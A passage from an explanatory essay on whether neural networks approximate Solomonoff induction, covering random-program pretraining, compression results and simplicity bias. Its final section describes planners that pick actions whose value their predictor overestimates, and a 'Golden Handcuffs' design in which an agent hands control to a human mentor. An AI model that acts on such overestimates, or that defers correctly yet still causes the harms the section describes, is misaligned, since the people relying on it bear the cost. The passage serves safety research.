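On the random programs, larger networks did better, and every type of network lost less than an upper bound on Solomonoff induction's loss. This bound is loose. If the sampler produces a program with probability 2^(−30), the ideal mixture loses at most 30 bits on that program's output, but it may lose only 10 if many other programs print the same thing. A network that lost 25 bits would then beat the bound but lose 15 bits more than the ideal mixture. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee their networks come close to the universality of Solomonoff induction.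 Training transformers on random programs also improved their accuracy on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, but only slightly.

More recent work extends these results to ordinary data. According to supporters of the Solomonoff view, *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) shows that a model predicts text better if it is first trained on random computations. They also report that ordinary language models predict the output of random programs reasonably well without extra training. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) bring much of this research together in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*. They argue that a model trained to predict a huge and varied collection of data learns to compress it, and does much of the computation for Bayesian inference in advance, during training.

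Other results are less favourable. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2025), Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues trained small transformers on 165 gigabytes of text, images and audio, then tested how well they compressed data. A good predictor can compress data because it can give likely symbols short codes. The small models learned to handle several types of data well, but they generally did poorly on types missing from their training, which a universal predictor would also learn.

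They also point out that large language models compress data worse than standard programs when the model's size counts as part of the compressed file. Suppose a 14-gigabyte model shrinks a 10-gigabyte file to 1 gigabyte. Someone without the model needs 15 gigabytes to recover the file, which is more than the file itself. The comparison matters because Solomonoff induction lowers a hypothesis's prior weight according to its full length. It somewhat understates how well a model compresses when people use it on many files, since they need to store the model only once.

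The theory has also had some influence on engineering. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) tries to approximate the best possible compression algorithm with a neural network, and applies the result to a well-known set of visual puzzles. But *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) observes that theories of universal induction have not led directly to practical goals for training large networks. The link between prediction and compression has been more useful to engineers than the definition of M.

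### What good predictions show

Even excellent predictions would not prove that a network works like Solomonoff induction, because any good predictor will exploit the obvious patterns in its data, whether or not it weights programs by their length. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* concludes that success at prediction is "compatible with, but not diagnostic of" such induction. The predictors that Young mentions are an extreme case, since they match M's optimality without being Solomonoff mixtures. One comes from a machine that begins by printing 0 or 1 with equal probability. This machine is not universal, because it cannot imitate a machine that prints nothing.

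Evidence about a network's biases before training has the same limit. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 experiment in which Chris Mingard and colleagues set the parameters of networks at random. The networks computed simple functions far more often than complicated ones, with a function counted as simple if a common compression program could shorten its description. Sterkenburg accepts that this may help explain why networks learn well, but he denies that it shows a bias towards simplicity in any universal sense, because a different compression program would define a different bias.

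The step from prediction to action is even larger. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, studies an agent that plans with an approximate predictor. Unlike a passive predictor, which meets whatever situations the world produces, a planner chooses its situations, and it tends to choose those whose value its predictor overestimates.

Suppose Ruth's records cover two couriers. The usual one delivers on time in 50% of cases, and a cheaper one, which appears in 1% of the records, does so in 40%. A predictor gets the usual courier right but gives the cheaper one a 55% chance of being on time. Its extra log loss is about 0.065 bits on each record of the cheaper courier, or 0.00065 bits averaged over all the records. It would get an excellent score on almost any test of prediction. But a planner that relies on it will use the cheaper courier every time, and more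 of Ruth's deliveries will be late.

Suwandi's theorem gives the size of this danger. If the planner enters a situation at most c times as often as the training data did, and total reward lies between 0 and 1, the error in a plan's predicted value is at most

√(ln 2 × c × η / 2)

For the cheaper courier, c is 100, so the error can be as large as 0.15, which equals the predictor's actual error. For the usual courier, c is about 1, so the error is at most about 0.015. If the planner might also enter situations that the training data covered even more thinly, the bound increases by the probability that it does. If the data contain no examples of an action, a perfect training score does not restrict what the model predicts for it.

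The penalty for approximation can also grow when rare actions combine with rare environments. If a certain kind of job has a prior weight of one in a thousand and the planner takes an action a hundred times more often than it occurred in training, the penalty can reach the order of 100,000η. Suwandi proves that penalties of this form occur in infinitely many computable environments.

These results count against the claim that adding action to a good predictor is a detail engineers can fill in. They also show what it takes to add it safely. In a design called Golden Handcuffs, an ideal agent hands control to a human mentor when the value it expects falls below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an approximate version can misjudge the value by up to 0.06. If the approximate agent hands over whenever its own estimate is below 0.56, it will do so in every case where the ideal agent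 would, and in some where the ideal agent would not. Raising the threshold in this way lets an agent that someone could build keep part of the ideal agent's delegation, but the correction covers only the decision to hand over. Suwandi gives an example in which the approximate agent makes the same decisions about handing over as the ideal one but does not avoid the same harmful events.

A model trained on records of people at work may learn to predict when Ruth will put a colleague in charge of a job, and to do that well it may need to represent trust, skill and deadlines internally. This would be evidence that prediction can lead a system to represent the parts of agency that the theories leave out. But the model's training loss depends on how accurately it predicts Ruth's decisions, including her mistakes, and not on how those decisions turn out.
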